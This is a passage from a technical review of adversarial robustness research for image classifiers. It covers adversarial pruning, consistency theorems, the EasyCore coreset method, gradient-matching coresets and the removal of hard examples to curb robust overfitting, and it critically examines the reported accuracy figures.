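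They considered keeping the largest separated subset, as adversarial pruning later did, but rejected this as unstable even for large datasets. Their method first marks a point as reliably labelled if its label matches a clear majority of its neighbours and every training point within $r$ of it has the same clear majority among its own neighbours. It then keeps every marked point and as many of the others as separation allows. With their settings and 2,000 training points, a clear majority means more than 95% of about 157 neighbours.

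They tested the method on half-moons, MNIST 1s and 7s, and a dataset for estimating the age of abalone (a shellfish) from physical measurements. When the attacker knew the classifier, the method beat ordinary 1-nearest-neighbour classification and adversarial training on half-moons and abalone at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly worse against small attacks and better against large ones. Their theory suits data with many points for each feature, but they used only 2,000 training images for MNIST, which has 784 features.

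Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri also used weaker attacks than the exact one that came later, so the robust accuracies they report are probably too high, both for their own method and for the alternatives. On an undefended 1-nearest-neighbour classifier for MNIST 1s and 7s, Yang and colleagues found adversarial examples at an average distance of 0.161 with one of these attacks and 0.070 with the exact attack. When they compared the two pruning methods under the exact attack, adversarial pruning had the higher ratio on five datasets and tied on the other four.

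The methods also have different goals. Keeping every reliably labelled point makes the classifier robust wherever the Bayes optimal classifier is robust, while adversarial pruning is meant to produce the $r$-optimal classifier. In the example where the likelier class keeps switching, the Bayes optimal classifier is not robust anywhere.

### When pruning reaches the best possible classifier

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri gave the first proof that adversarial pruning converges. They call a learning method $r$-consistent if, with enough training data, its astuteness at any radius slightly below $r$ comes arbitrarily close to the $r$-optimal classifier's astuteness at $r$. Their theorems cover two-class methods that predict by a weighted vote of the training labels, where $w_i(x)$ is the weight of training point $i$ at input $x$.

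If the classes are already more than $2r$ apart, it is enough that distant points lose their influence. For every pair of distances $0 < a < b$, the method has to satisfy

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{\|x'-x\| \le a} \; \sum_{i:\,\|x_i - x'\| > b} w_i(x')\Big] = 0$$

The sum is the total weight of training points more than $b$ from $x'$. The condition uses the largest value over all $x'$ within $a$ of $x$ because an attacker can move the input to any of these points. Classical conditions for clean accuracy only require the weight of distant points to vanish at $x$ itself. When the classes are closer together or overlap, the theorem requires a similar condition on the pruned training set.

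Nearest-neighbour classifiers satisfy the condition as long as $k$ shrinks to zero as a share of the training set as the set grows, so $k = 1$ is enough after pruning. Kernel classifiers, which weight training points by a decreasing function of distance, satisfy it if that function falls fast enough, as the usual Gaussian does, and its width shrinks to zero.

Histogram classifiers can be vulnerable to attack even when the classes are well separated. They divide the input space into cells and label each by a vote of the training points in it. Suppose the positives lie between 0 and 0.25, the negatives lie between 0.5 and 1, and the cell from 0.25 to 0.5 is empty. If empty cells count as negative by default, the boundary is at 0.25, at the edge of the positives. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can then push every positive above 0.15 across it. If the classes are equally common, robust accuracy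 is 80%, although a threshold in the middle of the gap would give 100%. Pruning creates a gap between the classes, but the learning method still has to put the boundary well inside it.

Experiments on half-moons agreed with the theory. On noiseless data, where the classes were already separated, astuteness at a radius of 0.1 approached 1 for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and 0.5 for the histogram as the training set grew. On noisy data with pruning, astuteness at a radius of 0.09 was about 0.8 for the 1-nearest-neighbour classifier and about 0.7 for the histogram. The theorems do not establish how much data a method needs to get close to the limit.

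Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later criticised the use of one radius for a whole dataset in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021), because a large radius reduces accuracy where the classes are close, while a small one gives less protection than is possible where they are far apart. They propose aiming instead for a classifier that matches the Bayes optimal classifier wherever data occur and, everywhere else, uses the Bayes optimal prediction at the nearest input where data occur. This loses no clean accuracy and gives each region as much protection as its surroundings allow. Nearest neighbours converge to this classifier without pruning if, as the number of training points $n$ increases, $k$ grows faster than $\log n$ but $k/n$ tends to zero. The proposed classifier doesn't maximise robust accuracy at any particular perturbation budget, so a developer who has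 to withstand a known attack may still prefer pruning.

### Why the guarantee fails for deep networks on raw pixels

Pruning has an effect only if training points from different classes are close together, and in image datasets they are not. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from every training image to the nearest image of another class. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 was 0.212 apart, but at the usual budget of 0.031, two images conflict only if they are within 0.062 of each other. Pruning would remove no CIFAR-10 images until $r$ reached 0.106, more than three times the budget.

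| Dataset | Usual budget | Pruning threshold at that budget | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Pruning would remove some of these, which may help clean the data, but they are too few to explain why networks are vulnerable.

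Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the conflict graph to many classes and reached a similar conclusion for ℓ2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error on the dataset is 0 at budgets of 1 and 2, but the best certified models had errors of 60% and 80%. A network trained with TRADES on only three classes (planes, birds and ships) still had an error of about 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was near 0.

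The images therefore resemble the separated points on the line, with plenty of room between the classes, but Paiton and colleagues' measurements showed that a standard network still puts its boundary very close to the images. Removing the closest images of different classes would widen a gap that is already wide enough, and the network could still put its boundary at the edge of the gap, as the histogram does.

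The convergence theorems also do not apply to deep networks. They require predictions to depend on nearby training points and the influence of distant points to vanish. A network learns one set of parameters from all its training examples, so a training image can affect predictions on inputs far from it.

A developer could prune in another space, such as the activations of a trained network's last hidden layer, where some images of different classes do lie close together. But converting a radius in that space into a perturbation budget in pixels would require a tight Lipschitz constant, which is hard to get for an ordinary network.

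In *A Closer Look*, Yang and colleagues blame the training methods, which either leave the network's outputs changing too sharply around the data or fail to generalise from the training set to new images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also describes the difficulty as one of learning robust classifiers that generalise well. So if removing examples helps a deep network, it must do so by changing what the network learns and how well that generalises. One possible mechanism, described in *Robust Alignment* (2026), is that a network memorises hard examples during adversarial training, which makes its boundary more complicated. Theorems on hard examples in adversarial training support a version of this argument for simple models, but *Robust Alignment* still calls how to treat points near the boundary an open question.

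## Training only on easy images: EasyCore

EasyCore changes what a network learns by leaving the hardest images out of its training set. Ramesh and colleagues published the method in October 2025, six years after Carlini and colleagues tried a smaller version of the same idea.

### Training on 5,000 well-represented images

Carlini and colleagues ranked training images from outliers to well-represented examples, which are typical of their class. They trained networks on slices of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking, then measured the average ℓ∞ perturbation an attack needed to change each network's predictions. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, networks trained on well-represented images required perturbations about twice as large as networks trained on outliers did. On MNIST, where nearly every image is clear, the choice of slice made no significant difference.

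Standard training on all of CIFAR-10 produced a network about as robust as those trained on 5,000 well-represented images, a tenth of the dataset. Leaving out the other images therefore did not clearly improve robustness. The twofold gap may have more to do with how poor a training set the outliers make, since many of them have wrong or misleading labels.

The easiest images were not the best for clean accuracy either. In a separate experiment, Carlini and colleagues ranked the images by distance to the decision boundary and trained on slices of 5,000. The best CIFAR-10 slice started at the 60th percentile and gave a test accuracy of 77%. The best MNIST slice was the one nearest the boundary, which gave nearly 99%. When they took larger sets from either end of the CIFAR-10 ranking, the images far from the boundary gave higher accuracy up to about 20,000 images, and the images near it gave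 higher accuracy beyond that. They conclude that well-represented images are most useful when the task is hard and data are scarce.

### How EasyCore selects images

EasyCore ranks images by AIGN, the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels. It has three steps:

1. Train one network on the full dataset and compute each image's AIGN from copies saved after every epoch.
2. Sort the images and keep a chosen fraction with the lowest values.
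3. Train a new network on those images alone, with standard or adversarial training.

A 60% coreset contains 30,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The selected images all have equal weight, and the selection stays fixed during training. For ImageNet, Ramesh and colleagues also balanced the number of images per class.

Scoring can use up the time that a smaller training set saves. With a 300-epoch scoring run, step 1 takes about 1,200 forward and backward passes per image. Adversarial training on the full dataset for 100 epochs, with 10 attack steps, takes about 2,200. Training on 60% of the images takes about 1,320, averaged over the full dataset, so the total with scoring is about 2,520, which is more than full training takes. With 20% of the images, the total is about 1,640. A coreset as large as 60% saves time only if the developer shortens the scoring run or reuses the ranking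 for several models.

### Why hard images might bend the boundary

A large enough network can fit every training image, including one surrounded by images of another class. To fit that image, the network has to bend its decision boundary around it, which can bring the boundary closer to ordinary images nearby. Ramesh and colleagues argue that a network trained without the hard images has a flatter boundary, farther from the easy ones. They expect many hard images to be farther from the boundary too, except those right beside it.

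They illustrate this with 1,200 points on a plane, divided into two classes. Their network has 1.3 million parameters, more than a thousand for each point. When trained on all the points, it learns a complicated boundary that curves around the harder ones. The boundary is simpler when the network is trained on only the easiest 720.

The classes in this example overlap. Four of the six clusters lie in a row with alternating classes. Neighbouring centres are 6 units apart and each cluster's points have a standard deviation of 2.3, so about 10% of a cluster's points fall past the midpoint towards a given neighbour. A network can fit those points only by making small pockets for them, just as the one-dimensional classifier had to move its threshold to fit a stray negative. CIFAR-10's classes do not overlap like this in pixel space, although some of its images have wrong or ambiguous labels.

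Ramesh and colleagues report no robust accuracy for the two-dimensional networks, and they did not measure the boundary's curvature in their image classifiers. The two-dimensional example shows how hard points can bend a boundary, but it isn't evidence that this happens with photographs.

### Results with standard training

Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with random subsets of the same size. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, attacked them with 20 steps of PGD and averaged the results over five runs.

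| Dataset | Share kept | Clean, EasyCore | Clean, random | Robust, EasyCore | Robust, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 57.95% | 58.73% | 46.66% | 44.63% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 77.40% | 84.56% | 51.71% | 54.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 85.02% | 91.42% | 52.12% | 49.82% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 89.57% | 93.30% | 56.11% | 49.51% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 22.60% | 23.97% | 18.86% | 16.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 53.12% | 55.06% | 34.43% | 29.33% |
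| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 65.77% | 69.02% | 33.27% | 25.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 72.01% | 73.76% | 31.88% | 24.45% |

Clean accuracy was lower with EasyCore in every row. Robust accuracy was higher in every row except CIFAR-10 at 20%, where it was also lower. The best result was on CIFAR-100 at 60%, where robust accuracy rose by 7.4 points and clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points. EasyCore also beat three established coreset methods there, the best of which reached 24.80% robust accuracy.

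These robust accuracies are for a budget of 8/2550, a tenth of the usual 8/255. At the usual budget, networks given standard training have almost no robust accuracy, so a smaller one is needed to see any difference between them. But a perturbation this small is of little practical interest, because it is less than one colour step and an attacker could not save it in an ordinary picture file without exceeding the budget. The results show that EasyCore moved the boundary slightly farther from some images, but not that it protects a network against the usual attack.

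Some of the gain could also come from accepting lower clean accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues do not compare methods at equal clean accuracy. In their results, training on a random 20% of CIFAR-10 gives 84.56% clean accuracy and a random 40% gives 91.42%, so a random subset of intermediate size should match EasyCore's 89.57%. The last column gives a rough estimate of that subset's robust accuracy, made by interpolating linearly between the two nearest results.

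| EasyCore coreset | Clean | Robust | Robust, random subset with equal clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 77.40% | 51.71% | about 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 85.02% | 52.12% | about 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 89.57% | 56.11% | about 51.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 53.12% | 34.43% | about 28.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 65.77% | 33.27% | about 26.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 72.01% | 31.88% | about 24.9% |

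On CIFAR-100 the advantage stays between 5.9 and 6.9 points. On CIFAR-10 it is about 5 points at 60%, but there is a loss of about 2 points at 40% and no advantage at 20%. A developer who wanted a CIFAR-10 network with 85% clean accuracy would have done better with a random 20% of the data than with the easiest 40%.

The ImageNet results are similar, at an even smaller budget of 4/2550. With 40% of the data, EasyCore had a clean accuracy of 66.93% and a robust accuracy of 19.46%, compared with 69.42% and 16.11% for a random subset. With 5%, it beat the random subset by more than 2 points on both measures. These figures come from a single run.

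### Results with adversarial training

The TRADES results are more relevant in practice because Ramesh and colleagues tested those networks at the usual budget of 8/255. The networks in this table were also trained at that budget.

| Dataset | Share kept | Clean, EasyCore | Clean, random | Robust, EasyCore | Robust, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 48.77% | 50.12% | 28.41% | 23.83% |
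| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 68.05% | 66.94% | 38.71% | 36.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 75.68% | 74.77% | 44.50% | 42.46% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 79.45% | 78.07% | 48.01% | 46.27% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 22.23% | 19.84% | 11.94% | 7.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20% | 39.12% | 34.72% | 19.90% | 14.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40% | 46.32% | 42.95% | 23.52% | 19.15% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 50.25% | 47.54% | 25.53% | 22.40% |

EasyCore had higher robust accuracy in every row and higher clean accuracy in all but one, so the gain in robustness here does not come from giving up clean accuracy. When the networks were trained at 4/255 instead, EasyCore had higher clean accuracy in all eight comparisons and higher robust accuracy in seven, with robust accuracy practically tied in the other.

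The contrast with standard training fits Carlini and colleagues' conclusions about hard tasks and scarce data. Adversarial training is harder than standard training, and CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10. When the task is hard and images are few, a network may learn more from typical examples than from exceptions. The advantage in robust accuracy also shrinks as the data grow, from 5.9 points at 20% of CIFAR-100 to 3.1 at 60%.

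On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the advantage disappeared sooner. Ramesh and colleagues trained and tested ResNet-50s at 4/255. EasyCore's robust accuracy was 3.2 points higher than random selection's at 5% of the data and 1.9 points higher at 20%. At 40%, its robust accuracy was 1.1 points lower (51.66% against 52.76%), though its clean accuracy was 0.9 points higher. Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless describe EasyCore as superior across the coreset sizes. They report no spread over repeated runs for this dataset, so differences of about a point could be noise.

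### Choosing images by their gradients

*Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* takes a different approach. Instead of looking for easy images, it looks for a small weighted set that would update the network in nearly the same way as the full dataset. Write $g_i$ for the gradient of image $i$'s loss with respect to the network's parameters, measured after an attack on the image. The method chooses a coreset $C$ and weights $w_j$ to make this error small:

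$$\Gamma = \Big\| \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \sum_{j \in C} w_j\, g_j \Big\|$$

Suppose three images have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add up to (2, 1). Weighting the first image by 2 and the third by 1 gives the same sum, so the second image is unnecessary.

A convergence theorem motivates this choice. Let $J(\theta)$ be the total loss under attack, $\theta_t$ the parameters at step $t$ of $T$, $\theta^*$ the best possible parameters, and $\bar\Gamma$ the average of the error over all the steps. For a convex loss with slope at most $\sigma$, and parameters that stay within $\Delta$ of $\theta^*$, a suitable step size gives

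$$\min_t J(\theta_t) \;\le\; J(\theta^*) + \Delta\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}} + \bar\Gamma\Big)$$

The first term in the brackets shrinks as training goes on, but the second stays large if the coreset is a poor match. The loss of a deep network is not convex, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the image classifiers in the experiments.

Finding the best coreset is NP-hard, so the method uses one of two existing approximations, CRAIG or GradMatch. CRAIG picks images whose gradients are close to those of many others and weights each by the number it represents. GradMatch adds one image at a time, choosing the one that best reduces the remaining error. To save time, both use gradients from the last layer only and choose whole batches instead of single images. Training starts on the full dataset, then switches to a coreset that the method usually reselects every 20 epochs. Each selection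 needs an attack on every training image, but reselecting more often takes little extra time. In a CIFAR-10 test with CRAIG, training was 1.77 times as fast as on the full data when the coreset was reselected every epoch, and 1.98 times as fast when it was reselected every 10 epochs.

Unlike Ramesh and colleagues, the paper compares its coresets with the full data. These are the results for GradMatch with half of the training images, under 50 steps of PGD with 10 restarts:

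| Network and training | Clean, all data | Clean, coreset | Robust, all data | Robust, coreset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.41% | 83.07% | 44.19% | 41.52% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, PGD | 83.14% | 80.67% | 41.39% | 45.23% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, PGD | 86.25% | 83.47% | 45.49% | 42.16% |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10, PGD, half the epochs | 86.79% | 84.28% | 48.86% | 48.98% |
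| ResNet-34, ImageNet-100, PGD | 67.10% | 65.18% | 40.52% | 40.72% |

Training took about half as long with the coreset, and clean accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points. Robust accuracy rose in one case, by 3.8 points for ResNet-18, fell in two and hardly changed in the others. The WideResNet results suggest that the gain may come from ending training earlier rather than from using less data or from the choice of images. Halving the number of epochs on the full data raised WideResNet's robust accuracy from 45.49% to 48.86%, probably because the longer run suffered from robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in adversarial training while training accuracy keeps rising. A coreset also shortens training, because it reduces the number of updates per epoch.

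In another of the paper's experiments, the images outside the coreset stayed in training without perturbation. For the ResNet-18 trained with PGD, this raised clean accuracy from 80.67% to 84.31% and lowered robust accuracy from 45.23% to 40.05%. Leaving an image out can therefore have quite different effects from keeping it in training unperturbed.

AutoAttack results are available for another kind of adversarial training, which limits perturbations by how different the images look instead of by an ℓ∞ budget. Training on 40% of CIFAR-10 gave 34.11% accuracy under ℓ∞ AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 37.96% for training on the full data.

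### EasyCore against gradient matching

Ramesh and colleagues compared EasyCore with the method described in an earlier paper, *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021). They used two versions of CRAIG. The first selected the coreset once, after 30 epochs of TRADES on the full data, and trained a new network on it. The second began the same way but reselected the coreset every 20 epochs. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255, with their results for random subsets added.

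| Selection method | CIFAR-10, 20% | CIFAR-10, 60% | CIFAR-100, 20% | CIFAR-100, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EasyCore | 38.71% | 48.01% | 19.90% | 25.53% |
| CRAIG, selected once | 36.05% | 44.27% | 10.27% | 15.52% |
| CRAIG, reselected | 40.26% | 45.98% | 12.66% | 17.51% |
| Random | 36.27% | 46.27% | 14.05% | 22.40% |

EasyCore had the best result in three of the four columns. But random selection also beat both versions of CRAIG in three columns, by almost 5 points or more on CIFAR-100 at 60%. In *Adversarial Coreset Selection*, GradMatch had a lower robust error than random selection at every size tested. Ramesh and colleagues trained each new network without the initial period of training on the full data, which the original paper calls important, so their comparison is weak evidence of how EasyCore would do against the method as designed.

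They suggest that reselection did worse on CIFAR-100 because it let hard images back into training. But random subsets also contain hard images, and they did better than the reselected coresets. The explanation could still be right if gradient matching picks hard images more often than random selection does, which is plausible because hard images tend to have large gradients. Counting the hard images in each coreset would show whether it does.

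Reselection took between 1.08 and 2 times as long as training on the EasyCore coreset. These figures exclude preparation time for both methods, including EasyCore's scoring run.

### The missing comparison with all the data

A developer deciding whether to discard images needs to know how a network trained on the coreset compares with one trained on all the data. None of Ramesh and colleagues' accuracy tables include this comparison. A gain over a random subset shows that easy images are the better choice for a training set of that size, which is useful to someone who can train on only a fifth of the data, but it doesn't show that the other four-fifths are harmful.

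The TRADES results suggest that training on the full data would do at least as well as EasyCore. For random subsets of CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose by 6.2 points between 20% and 40% of the data, and by 3.8 points between 40% and 60%. If the increases keep shrinking by the same factor, the full dataset would reach about 50%, compared with 48.01% for EasyCore at 60%. The same calculation for CIFAR-100 gives about 26%, compared with EasyCore's 25.53%. These estimates extrapolate from only three points, but the CIFAR-10 estimate is close to the 50.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported for TRADES on the full data at their highest weight.

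The best fraction to keep may also be above 60%, the largest that Ramesh and colleagues tested. Lee and colleagues, who did compare with full data, found that removing hard images from adversarial training helped most when they removed about a fifth.

Under standard training, removing images at random made the networks more robust to the tiny attack, even though the share of hard images stayed about the same. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 54.53% with 20% of the data and 49.51% with 60%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 29.33% to 24.45%. One possible reason is that networks trained on smaller subsets get fewer updates. With batches of 200 images, 300 epochs amount to 15,000 updates on 20% of CIFAR-10 and 45,000 on 60%. Mickisch and colleagues found that the average distance to the boundary shrinks as standard training goes on, so networks that get fewer updates may stop while the boundary is farther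 away.

### Do the hard images cause the difference?

Networks trained on EasyCore's subset and on a random subset of the same size get the same number of updates, so something about the selected images must explain EasyCore's advantage. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this advantage to the absence of hard images. Their main evidence comes from attacking CIFAR-10 images in order of AIGN. After standard training, the network trained on the easiest 60% did better than the comparison networks on easy images from both the training and test sets.

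EasyCore's coreset contains all of the 30,000 easiest images, while a random 60% contains only about 18,000 of them. The EasyCore network may therefore be more robust on easy images because it trained on more of them, rather than because it trained on no hard ones. A network trained on the full data is a better comparison, since its training set includes the same 30,000 easy images plus the 20,000 hard ones. Ramesh and colleagues plot such a network's results but don't give an overall score. That network also received 75,000 updates instead of 45,000, so the hard images are not the only difference.

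A cleaner experiment would train one network on the easy images and another on both the easy and hard images, with the same number of updates. Measuring the distance from the same easy test images to each network's decision boundary would show whether training on the hard images moves the boundary closer. Training a third network on both sets, with the hard images' labels corrected, would separate the effect of wrong labels from the effect of difficulty.

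The reported robustness may also be overstated because Ramesh and colleagues used only PGD, which can stall when a network's logits are very large. Standard training for 300 epochs on easy images might produce a very confident network, so part of its robust accuracy could come from PGD missing adversarial examples that exist. Running AutoAttack on the 10,000 test images would check this and take little compute compared with the training.

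Other results favour hard images. *On Adversarial Training without Perturbing all Examples* trained on every image but attacked only some of them. Attacking hard images tended to make the network more robust on the other images than attacking easy ones did, but this effect weakened on more complex datasets. This is compatible with EasyCore's results, because a hard image can be worth attacking in a large training set and still be a poor choice for a small one. *Sparse Adversarial Perturbation-Driven Scalable Coreset Optimization* conflicts with EasyCore more directly, because it also selects a coreset but prioritises images near the decision boundary.

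As of December 2026, there appears to be no independent replication of EasyCore and no later version with the missing comparisons.

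## Removing hard examples from adversarial training

EasyCore beat random subsets under TRADES, but Ramesh and colleagues did not compare it with training on every image. Others have made that comparison for adversarial training, and some found that leaving out the hardest images gives higher robust accuracy than using the full dataset. They argue that networks memorise hard images late in training, and that this causes robust overfitting.

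### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training usually begins with a high learning rate, which changes the parameters a lot at each step, and lowers it once or twice later. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first reduction and then falls, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, measured the fall for ResNet-18s trained for 200 epochs at a budget of 8/255. They cut the learning rate to a tenth at epochs 100 and 150. These are the robust accuracies under AutoAttack:

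| Dataset | Best epoch | Last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 47.99% | 42.08% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.61% | 18.41% |
| SVHN | 45.09% | 40.36% |

Robust accuracy did not fall at small budgets. Lee and colleagues found that test accuracy in standard training dropped only slightly after the same cut in the learning rate.

The simplest remedy for overfitting is early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the epoch that did best on held-out images. Rice, Wong and Kolter found in 2020 that other common remedies, such as data augmentation, did no better, according to Yu and colleagues. Early stopping requires almost no extra computation, so a method that removes images should have to beat the best epoch on the full data, not just the last epoch, which is much easier to beat.

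### Training on easy or hard images alone

In 2021, Liu and colleagues made an early case against training on hard images. They ranked CIFAR-10 images by average loss under attack and trained ResNet-18s on the 10,000 easiest, 10,000 random or 10,000 hardest, with 1,000 from each class. With PGD training at 8/255, robust overfitting occurred on the random images but not on the easiest. Training on the hardest images gave robust test accuracy no better than the 10% expected from guessing, and changing the learning rate or the optimiser did not help.

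Standard training on the hard images alone still reached a reasonable test accuracy. Something about combining these images with strong attacks makes them useless as the only training data.

In a normal training set the hard images are a minority, so Liu and colleagues also trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on ten groups of increasing difficulty. The loss on the easiest group fell first. Late in training, the losses on the harder groups fell fastest, and robust test error rose at the same time. This timing fits their explanation but doesn't establish cause, because many other things about the network change when the learning rate drops.

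They then estimated how steep each network's function is, using an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. The figures below are in units of 10,000.

| Training images | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| Random 10,000 | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| Hardest 10,000 | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

At 8/255, the bound for the hardest images is 39 times the bound for the easiest. Such bounds are often very loose, so the true constants could be much closer together. Larger logits would also raise the constant without moving the decision boundary.

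Liu and colleagues support the comparison with a theorem that bounds the constant from below. For a network with $b$ parameters trained on $n$ examples of $D$ dimensions, the bound is approximately

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \gtrsim \frac{\gamma}{128}\sqrt{\frac{nD}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}}, \qquad \gamma = \sigma^2 + h^2 - C$$

Here $\sigma^2$ measures how unpredictable the label is from the input, $h$ is how far attacks can move the output, and $C$ is the remaining training error. The other constants describe the data and the range of possible parameters. The bound implies that fitting noisier labels under a stronger attack requires a steeper function. But $\gamma$ is at most 2, so for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and the 11 million parameters of a ResNet-18, the bound is below 0.03 even if $c$ and the logarithm are both 1. The estimates in the table are in the hundreds of thousands or millions for the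 hardest images. The theorem gives a reason to expect the ordering, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the size of the difference.

### Why harder data can generalise worse

A second theorem from Liu and colleagues gives exact error rates for a simpler case. The data have two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and $K$ levels of difficulty. An example at level $k$ comes from a normal distribution centred on $y\,r_k\,\eta$, where $\eta$ is a vector of length 1. A small $r_k$ puts the two classes close together, which makes the examples hard to classify.

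A linear classifier trains adversarially on $n$ examples from one level $l$, then faces an ℓ2 attacker on a test set drawn from all the levels. Its robust error is

$$\mathcal{R}(r_l, \epsilon) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k\, \Phi\big(r_k\, g(r_l) - \epsilon\big)$$

where $p_k$ is the share of test examples at level $k$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. The function $g(r_l)$ measures how well the classifier has found the true direction, with 1 meaning a perfect match. When $D$ is much larger than $n$, it is roughly

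$$g(r_l) \approx \frac{r_l}{\sqrt{r_l^2 + D/n}}$$

With 100 training examples in 10,000 dimensions, $g$ is 0.45 for training at $r = 5$ and 0.89 for training at $r = 20$. On test examples at $r = 5$ with no attack, the classifier trained on hard examples is wrong 1.3% of the time, and the one trained on easy examples is almost never wrong. An attack with $\epsilon = 1$ raises their error rates to 10.8% and 0.03%, respectively. The classifier trained on easy examples does better even on hard test examples, and an attack widens the gap, as a corollary to the theorem also states.

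Much of this follows from giving every level the same direction $\eta$. An easy example then carries the same information as a hard one but with less noise, so there is no reason to prefer the hard one. A hard photograph, however, may show something the easy ones don't, such as a cat seen from behind.

The theorem also requires the training data to be separable under attack and the number of dimensions to exceed about $10\,n\log n$. For 10,000 examples, that means more than 930,000 dimensions, whereas a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem compares training only on easy examples with training only on hard ones, so it does not cover adding hard examples to easy ones.

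Liu and colleagues tested whether removing hard examples helps by training on the easiest 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, then the easiest 20,000, and so on up to the full set. With early stopping, each larger set produced a better model, and the same was true on SVHN. Without early stopping, larger sets did not always produce better models. These results suggest that hard images are useful until the network starts to memorise them, and that a developer who stops training in time does not need to remove any.

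### Removing the images that networks learn least reliably

Other experiments found a gain from removal even with early stopping. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, scored each image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly under attack:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\,\big|\{t : \hat{k}_t(x+\delta) = y\}\big|$$

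Dong and colleagues called images with low scores low-quality. Many looked ambiguous, but after inspecting samples, the researchers concluded that the images were not simply mislabelled. They removed the lowest-scoring images before training and compared the result with removing the same number at random. They evaluated the best epoch of each run using AutoAttack at 8/255.

Removing images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. With PGD training, up to 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 or 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a smaller version of ImageNet) could be removed, starting with the lowest-quality images, and robust accuracy fell by less than a point. Removing only the very lowest-quality images raised robust accuracy above the full-data result on CIFAR-10 with both PGD and TRADES, and on the other two datasets with TRADES.

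Removing hard examples, about 30% of the images under PGD training and about 50% under TRADES, eliminated robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Removing images at random did not, so the smaller training set was not the reason.

The measured effect of removing low-quality images depends on the attack. Under a 10-step PGD attack, networks trained with PGD on the full data often looked more robust than those trained without these images. Under AutoAttack, the full-data networks were about as robust or less robust. A developer who tested with PGD alone could therefore miss the benefit of removal. Dong and colleagues removed the images to study their effect. They do not recommend removal as a defence because it inevitably lowers clean accuracy.

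### Removing a fifth of CIFAR-10

Lee and colleagues ranked CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images by how often the network misclassified them during training, then removed either the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest. They trained a WideResNet with PGD at a budget of 8/255 and tested it with adaptive auto attack (A³), which is similar to AutoAttack but more efficient.

| Images removed | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
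|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19% | 51.80% |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27% | 49.71% |
| 10,000 hardest | 84.70% | 53.36% |

Removing the hardest images raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5. Removing the easiest ones lowered robust accuracy and barely changed clean accuracy.

As the share of images removed increased from 0 to 35%, robust accuracy rose until about 20%, then began to fall. The turning point differed for other perturbation budgets, so a developer can't reuse a cut-off chosen for one budget at another. The gain also shrank as the budget did. Removing 10% of the images raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points at 8/255 and 0.7 at 4/255, but lowered it by 0.3 at 2/255.

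In this series, the network trained on all the images for the first 90 of 110 epochs and without the hard ones for the last 20. The learning rate fell at epochs 100 and 105, so the removal covered just the period when memorising happens. Removing images this late saves very little time, unlike EasyCore or the removals by Dong and colleagues, which shrink the training set from the start.

Lee and colleagues also removed the 5,000 hardest images from the start and measured accuracy at the end of training. Robust accuracy was 48.81%, compared with 46.07% for the full data. The 2.7-point gain is larger than most of the others, but both figures are below the 51.80% that the full data gave at its best epoch in the other experiment. The comparison is rough because the training schedules may differ, but it suggests that early stopping on all the images improves robust accuracy more than removing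 the hardest tenth and training to the end.

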